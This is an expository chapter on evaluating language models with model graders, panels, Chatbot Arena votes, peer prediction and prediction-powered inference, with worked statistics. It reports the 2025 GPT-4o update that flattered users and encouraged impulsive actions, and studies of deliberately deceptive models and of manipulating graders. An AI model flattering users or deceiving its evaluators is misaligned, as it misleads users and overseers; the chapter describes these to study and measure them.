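A grader shows self-preference when it scores its own replies higher than their quality justifies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared graders' average scores for their own outputs with their average scores for other models' outputs. The difference ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. These raw gaps are weak evidence of self-preference, because a good model may deserve a higher score. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

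*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality by subtracting gold judgments from a grader's scores for its own replies. Suppose a grader gives its own explanations an average of 4.5 and other models' explanations 3.9, while experts give them 4.3 and 3.8. The grader's scores are 0.2 points too high for its own explanations and 0.1 too high for the others, so only 0.1 of the 0.6 gap could be self-preference.

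A grader may also miss mistakes in answers to questions it can't solve itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more strongly a grader prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer to the same question from a model of similar ability.

Using a grader from another developer removes direct self-preference. It may also avoid favouritism towards related models, a bias that several studies cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) report. The new grader may still make the same mistakes as the old one.

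### Panels and shared errors

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders, usually by taking the majority or the median. This works best when the graders make mistakes on different replies. Suppose three graders each pass or fail ten explanations, and each gets two wrong:

| Where the errors fall | Majority verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| On six different explanations | 10 of 10 |
| On the same two explanations | 8 of 10 |

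In the second case, the panel is no better than one grader. Its graders agree on all ten explanations, including the two they get wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If k graders make errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Nine graders from seven developers judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 items with 100 human labels each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

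The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single grader 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than the best grader. But finding the best grader requires labels. Without them, a panel can still protect against choosing a poor grader, since on the first dataset it beat its members' average of about 67.5%. Unanimity was weak evidence of correctness, because when all nine graders agreed on an item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

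Using graders from different developers helped very little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed doesn't eliminate shared errors, and that its ten graders were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Asking the same model repeatedly can be even less useful. In Yang and colleagues' study, repeated votes from a Qwen3 model on LLMBar had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04, independent votes.

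Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* studies decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. The researchers took the 84 rating-scale errors that one such model, Jev, made most confidently, and checked what three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, had decided in the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) made the same error as Jev, compared with 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. A panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than its best member. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, though, because the human raters had disagreed in 62 of the 72 cases that had several ratings.

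*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends having each grader score one criterion, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy. In the experiment with Jev, narrower criteria didn't remove the overlap in errors. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's confident errors when they judged one criterion at a time, and 96.8% when they read the whole rubric. Google also recommends comparing at least two models. This can show that a grader's behavior has changed, but not that graders that agree are right.

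A panel of model graders may be most useful for deciding which verdicts people should check. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority votes were wrong 19% to 37% of the time on five benchmarks. They estimated the risk that each verdict was wrong from the graders' uncertainty, mismatches between graders and, where available, how much the verdicts changed when the order or rubric changed. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the error rate was 23.0% overall but 6.2% for the half of the verdicts with the lowest estimated risk. A simpler measure of uncertainty achieved most of this reduction, with an error rate of 7.9%.

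### Repeatable but invalid grades

A grader that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, but its verdicts would not depend on the quality of the replies. Norman and colleagues found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B, which had the highest repeatability of the graders they tested for repeatability, at 0.992, and also the largest position bias. They recommend measuring position bias before calling any highly repeatable grader reliable.

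Statistics borrowed from school testing can mislead in a less obvious way. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, which is high when answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others too:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that meet item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula does not separate the grader's errors from real differences between the answers.

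Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of their ten checklist items was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A KR-20 of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of a mediocre grader here, since a perfect grader would have scored almost the same.

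The KR-20 value depends mostly on how much the answers differ in quality. The answers contained about 55% of the items, so the sum in the formula is about 10 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 2.5. The correct totals had a variance of about 4.7, which gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7) ≈ 0.52. If the answers had all been about equally good, the variance would have been close to 2.5 and KR-20 close to 0, even with perfect grading. In simulations with Claude's measured error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

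Comparing the verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. Claude accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer, but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. With a checklist for the road map, a grader like this would rarely overlook the route through C when an explanation included it, but would sometimes give credit for it when the explanation left it out. The answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so error rates would probably be higher in ordinary grading. Narrow criteria also made the errors easier to locate. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines would be a sensible first step.

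## Evidence from systems in use

The methods described so far mostly rely on predesigned tests. Once a model is in use, people bring requests that no tester thought of, the answers matter to them, and a conversation can go on for as long as they need. A traveller may ask for the routes to F halfway through planning a holiday, then come back the next day because road B-D is closed. Simulated users reproduce only some of these conditions.

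Records of use also differ from a test in that users choose their own requests, so one model may get harder ones than another. The people who leave feedback may differ from those who don't, and nobody supplies the right answer. If the traveller clicks a thumbs-up before setting off, the click shows only that the reply looked good, because the traveller hasn't yet found out whether its roads exist.

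### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how a visitor types any request and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only afterwards, so a model's reputation can't influence the vote. Both models also answer the same request, a control that most records of use lack.

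The voters don't represent users as a whole. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, calls them "model enthusiasts", and 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English. Those conversations averaged only 1.3 turns, so the early votes are weak evidence about long dialogue. The voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses the site to study such changes, because many of the models there are fixed versions that people keep judging for months.

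A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes. The site then displays them on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a conversion that genai4a11 sets out in code:

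P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

In the text ranking that Arena (2026), as the site is now called, published on 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points. The formula gives these chances that a voter would prefer it to four other models, leaving out ties:

| Opponent | Score | Gap | Chance that Gemini 4 Carbon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
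| Claude Opus 4.7 (10th) | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

A voter who compared the first and tenth models would therefore prefer the tenth almost half the time.

The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that voters have never compared. If X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. The odds for X against Z are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance that X wins. This prediction could be wrong if voters like X and Z for different reasons.

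As with any paired comparison, the scores are only relative, so a high score doesn't show that a model's replies are correct.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may reward a reply for being long or neatly formatted, a bias that some model graders share. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research organisation that ran the site at the time, describes an adjustment. It adds a term for the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

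P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − cz))

Here c is the estimated effect of length, and z is a normalised version of this ratio:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length of both replies makes it proportional. Replies of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do replies of 40 and 20 tokens, but the ratio is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. Similar terms cover headings, lists and bold text.

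Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in z raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. With the full adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Such an adjustment can penalise a reply for being complete, as it can when the grader is a model. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may be correlated, and hopes to separate their effects with randomised trials.

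### Private tests and published scores

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) criticised how Chatbot Arena was run. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

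Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. The researchers showed how much scores can vary by chance by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit noise by publishing only its best score. A margin of error of about 22 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about two standard deviations, or 22 points, too high.

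Arena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also dismisses the researchers' simulated gains because they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for these gains, with about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. But even 11 points is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

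New votes correct for luck, but they don't change which version the company chose. Arena considers it good that private testing helps companies find their best models. That is true if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but if voters are swayed by confident or flattering replies, private testing helps a company find the version that sways them most.

The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a model grader, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. Arena also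 says it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users, and that any company may test as many versions as the site can handle.

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Arena promised less, saying that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. This removes most of the effect of luck on the score, but readers still can't see the scores the company discarded.

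### The leaderboard in late 2026

The project has since become a company, which raised $150 million in January 2026 under the name LMArena. By 22 November, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Arena now lists each model's rank with the best and worst ranks it could have within the margins of error. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary for Chinese readers, gives margins of 10, 5 and 9 points for the top three models, so their scores overlap. The best model also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for web development but eighth for text.

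Arena now also uses votes from longer conversations. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it turns 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two, and has counted these votes since May. The comparisons include earlier context and tend to involve longer and harder requests. The votes also have two new biases, towards the model on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both by adding terms to the formula, as it does for length.

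Arena also evaluates agents from users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file, complain or try again. These signals can mislead too. One originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. In the road map example, a model that invented a road and withdrew it when corrected would have earned credit, but a model that listed both routes correctly at the start would have earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every reply it can judge.

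### When approval rewards flattery

Companies can use approval to train models as well as to evaluate them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, and training on approval contributed to the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

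The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates their effects.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. The results were good, as were those of most of the company's other tests. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it.

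The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The comparison with real users couldn't expose this fault, because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward. Suppose a traveller insists that road B-D is open, and the model agrees although the road is closed. The traveller may click thumbs-up, and the click would count in the model's favour in both training and the test. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but wouldn't have removed this bias. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and says concerns about behaviour can now block a launch even when users' reactions look good.

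### Rare failures and false alarms

Instead of waiting for users to complain, a company can have model graders read replies and flag possible failures. When failures are rare, most of the flags may be wrong even if the grader seldom makes a mistake. Suppose a service sends 100,000 replies, of which 100 are bad, and a grader catches 90 of the 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of good replies that it flags:

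| False-alarm rate | Bad replies flagged | Good replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that are bad. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an analyst would read about 12 flagged replies to find one bad one. Catching all 100 bad replies would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, so reducing false alarms helps far more.

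*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. MagicSchool's graders check replies after they are sent and pass possible failures to analysts, while a separate system blocks replies. Each grader checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off.

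A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the graders had reported over six months and confirmed only 6% of them. Some of the rest may have been real failures, since the second model could be wrong too. In another case, a supplier upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy grader, and the share of replies that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the replies had not become worse.

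The team made three changes to 21 graders. Sixteen of them now judge a reply up to three, four or five times, and raise a main alert only if every verdict is a fail. The team also chose the model for each grader separately, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tone and writing and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure. It rewrote most of the rubrics so that a reply fails only for clear, serious problems. For example, the rubric for excessive praise no longer fails a reply just for having three phrases of praise close together. The old version did so even if the reply also gave the student specific corrections.

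Requiring several fails means missing more real failures. If a grader's mistakes were independent, requiring three fails would cut a 10% false-alarm rate to 0.1%, but also the share of real failures caught from 90% to 73%. Repeated verdicts from one model tend to share errors, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

Rohlfs and colleagues compared the old and new graders on 2,482 artificial cases:

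| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

False alarms fell by 99%, from 3,978 to 45. The exact precision figures are less certain, because people checked all the later flags by hand but used fixed rules for some of the earlier ones. The team also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so the graders may do worse on new cases. Precision would also be lower in live use if failures were rarer there than in these cases. The results leave out five other graders, which check whether replies follow instructions, because the team couldn't reduce their flags enough.

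To test for missed failures, the team used 570 artificial replies with blatant faults, and the new graders caught them all. Some graders had very few of these cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The team had also removed borderline cases, many of which the new rubrics are designed to pass. The test therefore shows that the graders still catch blatant failures, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary ones they miss.

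People could look for missed failures by reading a random sample of the replies that no grader flagged. But if one in 2,000 of them is bad, a sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing no bad replies.

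## Estimating accuracy with few labels or none

People can check only a small share of a model's replies by hand. Model graders can judge all of them, but their verdicts alone don't show which verdicts are right. If several graders judge the same replies, a statistician can sometimes estimate each grader's accuracy from how often they agree, without knowing the correct verdict for any reply.

A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the classic method in 1979. As Ba and colleagues explain, it estimates the correct labels together with each grader's error rates. It starts from a rough guess at the labels, such as the majority verdict on each reply, and works out how often each grader would be wrong if that guess were true. It then uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each reply is to be good, giving more weight to the more accurate graders. It repeats the two calculations until the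 figures stop changing.

### Accuracy from agreement

A case with three graders shows where the information comes from. Suppose half of a large set of explanations of the road map are good and half are bad, and each grader passes or fails each explanation. Assume that each grader is equally accurate on good and bad explanations, and that the graders' errors are independent given the truth, so among explanations of the same quality, one grader's mistake doesn't change how likely another grader is to make one.

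Code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. The product of two graders' verdicts on an explanation is then +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Now code each grader's correctness in the same way, with +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its average is:

a = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

A perfect grader has a = 1, and one who guesses has a = 0. Two graders agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so the product of their verdicts equals the product of their correctness values. If their errors are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages. Writing c for the average product of two graders' verdicts:

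c₁₂ = a₁a₂, c₁₃ = a₁a₃, c₂₃ = a₂a₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so:

a₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If the graders' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who knew none of this would see only how often they agree:

| Graders | Agreement | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
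| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.9, the correct value. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies.

Two graders would not be enough, because an average product of 0.48 fits accuracies of 90% and 80% as well as 98% and 75%. Even with three graders, the products stay the same if every a changes sign, so graders with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same table. The method therefore has to assume that the graders are mostly better than chance. It also needs plenty of data. With only 100 explanations, c₂₃ could easily come out at 0.14 instead of 0.24, and the formula would give the first grader an impossible accuracy of 102%.

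Once the accuracies are known, they determine how much each vote should count. If the first grader passes an explanation and the other two fail it, the odds that it is good are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7), or about 0.96 to 1. The explanation therefore has a 49% chance of being good, even though the majority failed it.

The formula also assumes that graders are equally accurate on good and bad explanations, and its estimate can be wrong when they aren't. Suppose three graders pass every good explanation but also pass 40% of the bad ones. Each is right 80% of the time, but the formula gives 86%, because they always agree on the good ones. Dawid and Skene's full method avoids this assumption by estimating separate error rates for good and bad items.

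### Three graders with one source

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose all three graders copy their verdicts from one source that is right 70% of the time. They agree on every explanation, so all three average products are 1, and the formula gives each grader an estimated accuracy of 100%.

The formula can give an independent grader a lower accuracy estimate than graders that copy a shared source, even when the independent grader is more accurate. If the first two graders copy the 70% source and the third works alone with an accuracy of 90%, the formula gives the copiers 100% and the independent grader 66%.

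Partial overlap also distorts the result. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, the formula estimates each one's accuracy at about 85%.

With four graders, it is possible to detect some correlated errors. If all errors are independent, then c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must be equal, and two graders who copy each other break the equality. But if all four copy the same source, every product is 1, so the test doesn't detect the copying. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) mentions a newer method, CARE, which is meant to model graders' biases and correlations without labels. No such method can distinguish a mistake that all graders always make from a correct verdict, because both look the same in the data.

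Dawid and Skene's estimates can still help people decide which verdicts to check. Ba and colleagues used them as a baseline for ranking a panel's verdicts by uncertainty. On MMLU, the majority verdict was wrong 23.0% of the time overall but 9.3% of the time in the least uncertain half. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the error rate fell from 34.3% to 22.2%, so the least uncertain half still contained a large share of the panel's mistakes.

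### Scoring a review by what it reveals about another

Yes-or-no verdicts are easy to compare, but two good reviews of the same paper may not share a sentence. Peer prediction is a way to learn from agreement between such reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 to encourage honest reports on matters nobody can verify. It rewards people according to how well their report predicts someone else's.

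Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, adapted the idea to text. Their score, GEM, compares a candidate review with another person's review of the same work, which needn't be especially good. A language model calculates how probable the other review is, with and without the candidate in its prompt:

score = ln P(other review | candidate) − ln P(other review)

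Suppose someone else's explanation of the road map points out the bottleneck at D. If reading a candidate explanation that also mentions D makes the other explanation four times as probable, the candidate scores ln 4, or about 1.39. A sentence praising the map's clear layout would probably leave that probability unchanged and add nothing to the score.

Averaged over many works, the score estimates mutual information, which is how much one set of reviews reveals about another. The score should be hard to cheat, because rewording or padding a review without going back to the work can't increase the information it shares with an independent review. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality.

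One review may also make another easier to predict just because they share a style, so GPT-4o first rewrites both in the same style. A variant called GEM-S includes the abstract of the work in the prompt for both probabilities, so repeating the abstract doesn't raise a review's score.

The researchers first used about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals, which an instructor had graded A, B or C. GEM's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the grades, and GEM-S's 0.48. A GPT-4o grader did slightly better, at 0.54, while ROUGE-L managed −0.24. They then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine learning conference. The table shows how the average score changed, in standard deviations:

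| Change to the review | GPT-4o grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences filled in by GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replaced by a review based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The first three changes should lower the score, and the last two should not raise it. Missing sentences affected the GPT-4o grader's scores the most, but it gave higher scores to reviews invented by a model that had seen only the abstract. It also raised scores for rewording and padding by small but statistically significant amounts.

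The contents of the prompt also affect what the score measures. Several large models wrote more informative reviews than people did, according to GEM and to GEM-S with the abstract in the prompt. Human reviewers scored highest when the prompt also included the authors' own account of their paper's strengths and weaknesses. The researchers suggest that models earned much of their score by repeating points the authors had already made, which people tend to leave out.

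### Honest answers and shared mistakes

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) later made peer prediction simpler to run in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, using only yes-or-no answers from a language model. The model compares two responses to the same task, then one of them with a response to a different task, and judges each time whether the two responses have the same subject. A response scores well if the model answers yes for the first pair and no for the second. When the researchers altered responses to fool the evaluation, this method kept an AUROC above 0.70, while ordinary model graders fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

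Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, compared scores of this kind on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers. Model graders correlated best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate. The most robust score was a new one that splits the reference into single statements and checks whether the candidate supports each one. The theorem's protection applies to the true mutual information, which a language model can only estimate. The paper also shows that if the average estimate is never off by more than ε, a manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. But ε has to cover the manipulated texts too, and the language model may handle those especially badly.

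Peer prediction can also serve as a training reward. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), several models answer a question, and a small model with 135 million parameters predicts one answer after reading another. An answer scores well if it helps with the prediction. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rewards from a grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well. When the methods were used for evaluation, graders did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was over 100 times.

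Qiu and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a model can't expect to gain by deceiving when the others answer honestly. The proof doesn't cover models that deceive together. In the training experiment, only one of the four Llama copies that supplied answers had instructions to deceive, so the answers from the other three could support one another.

Honest answers can earn good scores even when they are wrong. If all but one model sincerely count towns instead of roads, each answer of five helps to predict the others and scores well. The model that correctly answers four may score lower because its answer is a poor guide to what the rest will say. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues acknowledge that their method may similarly rank GPT-4o first if every reviewer submits a review by GPT-4o.

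*Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* partly addresses the problem of workers secretly copying a model's answers. It measures how closely workers' answers match after taking into account labels from language models. If two workers approve an explanation only because the same model approved it, their agreement shouldn't raise their scores. But the evaluator needs suitable model labels, and the method can't correct for a shared source that nobody suspects.

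### Correcting a grader with 200 labels

A few expert labels can expose errors that no comparison among graders would reveal. If experts graded 50 of the explanations judged by the three copying graders, they would find an accuracy of about 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. That would rule out the formula's estimate of 100%.

Labels can also correct an estimate based on many more machine verdicts. Suppose a model grader passes 80% of 10,000 replies. Experts grade another 200, chosen at random from the same source, and the model grader judges these too:

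| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 128 | 28 |
| Grader fails | 4 | 40 |

The grader passes 78% of the 200 and the experts pass 66%, so the grader is 12 points too generous. Subtracting this from the large sample gives the corrected pass rate:

80% − (78% − 66%) = 68%

This is the simplest case of a method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. The 95% margin of error is:

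margin = 1.96 × √(D / n + G / N)

Here n is the number of replies with expert labels, and N is the number with only machine verdicts. G is the variance of the grader's verdicts, and D is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the experts'. The difference is +1 for 28 replies, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so D = 32/200 − 0.12² ≈ 0.146. G is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the margin is:

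1.96 × √(0.146 / 200 + 0.16 / 10,000) ≈ 0.053

The estimate is therefore 68%, give or take 5.3 points. With the experts' grades alone, it would be 66%, give or take 6.6 points. The experts would have to grade about 300 replies to reach 5.3 points without the machine grader, so the 10,000 machine verdicts add about as much precision as 100 more expert grades. A million machine verdicts would hardly narrow the margin further, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 expert grades.

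A poor grader can even make the estimate less precise. If the disagreements had been 40 and 16 instead of 28 and 4, the estimate would still be 68%, but the margin would be 7.2 points, wider than with the experts alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the weight of the machine verdicts, and essentially never does worse than either approach. In the original example, the weight is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 67.4% and a margin of 5.1 points.

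The correction is valid however bad the grader is, but only if the grader's verdicts do not depend on the data used for the correction, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. A team that rewrote its rubric until the grader matched the 200 expert labels would find too few disagreements with those labels and correct too little. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) points out that the expert labels must also be right. If experts disagree, as the Thai bar examiners did, the method reproduces the standard of whoever supplied the labels.

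### At most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much labelling any such correction can save. They begin with a case in which an uncorrected grader reverses a ranking. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are right on 80 of them. Models X and Y are both right on the same 80. Of the other 20, X gets 5 right and Y gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But the grader is wrong on those 20, so it marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, giving X a score of 95 and Y a score of 85.

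A grader that usually agrees with experts can still misjudge the gap between two models. If it agrees with them on a share r of a model's replies, its estimate of that model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Even with 90% agreement on both models, a 20-point gap could disappear from the estimates. Each new model therefore needs its own correction, based on labels for its own replies.

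The reduction in labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can get more accuracy from n labels than n / (1 − ρ²) labels would give alone, however many machine verdicts it uses. In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is about 0.41, so the limit is about 340 labels.

Their main theorem says that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the grader's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score. The labels can then be worth at most twice their number. To see why, suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 replies are bad, so its score is 90%. These three graders all agree with the experts on 90% of the replies:

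| Bad replies caught, out of 100 | Good replies failed, out of 900 | Most that each label can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.80 labels |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 labels |
| 0 | 0 | 1 label |

The grader makes as many mistakes as the model, so its mistakes obscure the model mistakes it is supposed to count. Even the first grader, which catches every bad reply, also flags one good reply for each bad one. The third passes every reply, so it catches no bad ones despite its 90% agreement.

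The theorem assumes yes-or-no scores and labels from a simple random sample. A related result covers graders that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the grader is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If judging is much easier than the task, the limit rises. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four labels. The road map is an extreme case, since a program can check a proposed route perfectly.

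In the researchers' tests with yes-or-no scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, the limit stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Many of the other values were well below two, even for some models weaker than their grader. Both graders and the models they grade have since become stronger, and the theorem still applies whenever a new model is at least as good as its grader.

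### Limits on the grader's error rates

Most of the information in the expert labels goes to estimating the grader's error rates. A formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) implies that if an evaluator knew exactly how often the grader catches a bad reply and how often it fails a good one, the 200 labels and 10,000 verdicts would together be about as informative as 4,300 expert labels. Nobody knows these rates exactly, but an evaluator may be able to rule out implausible values.

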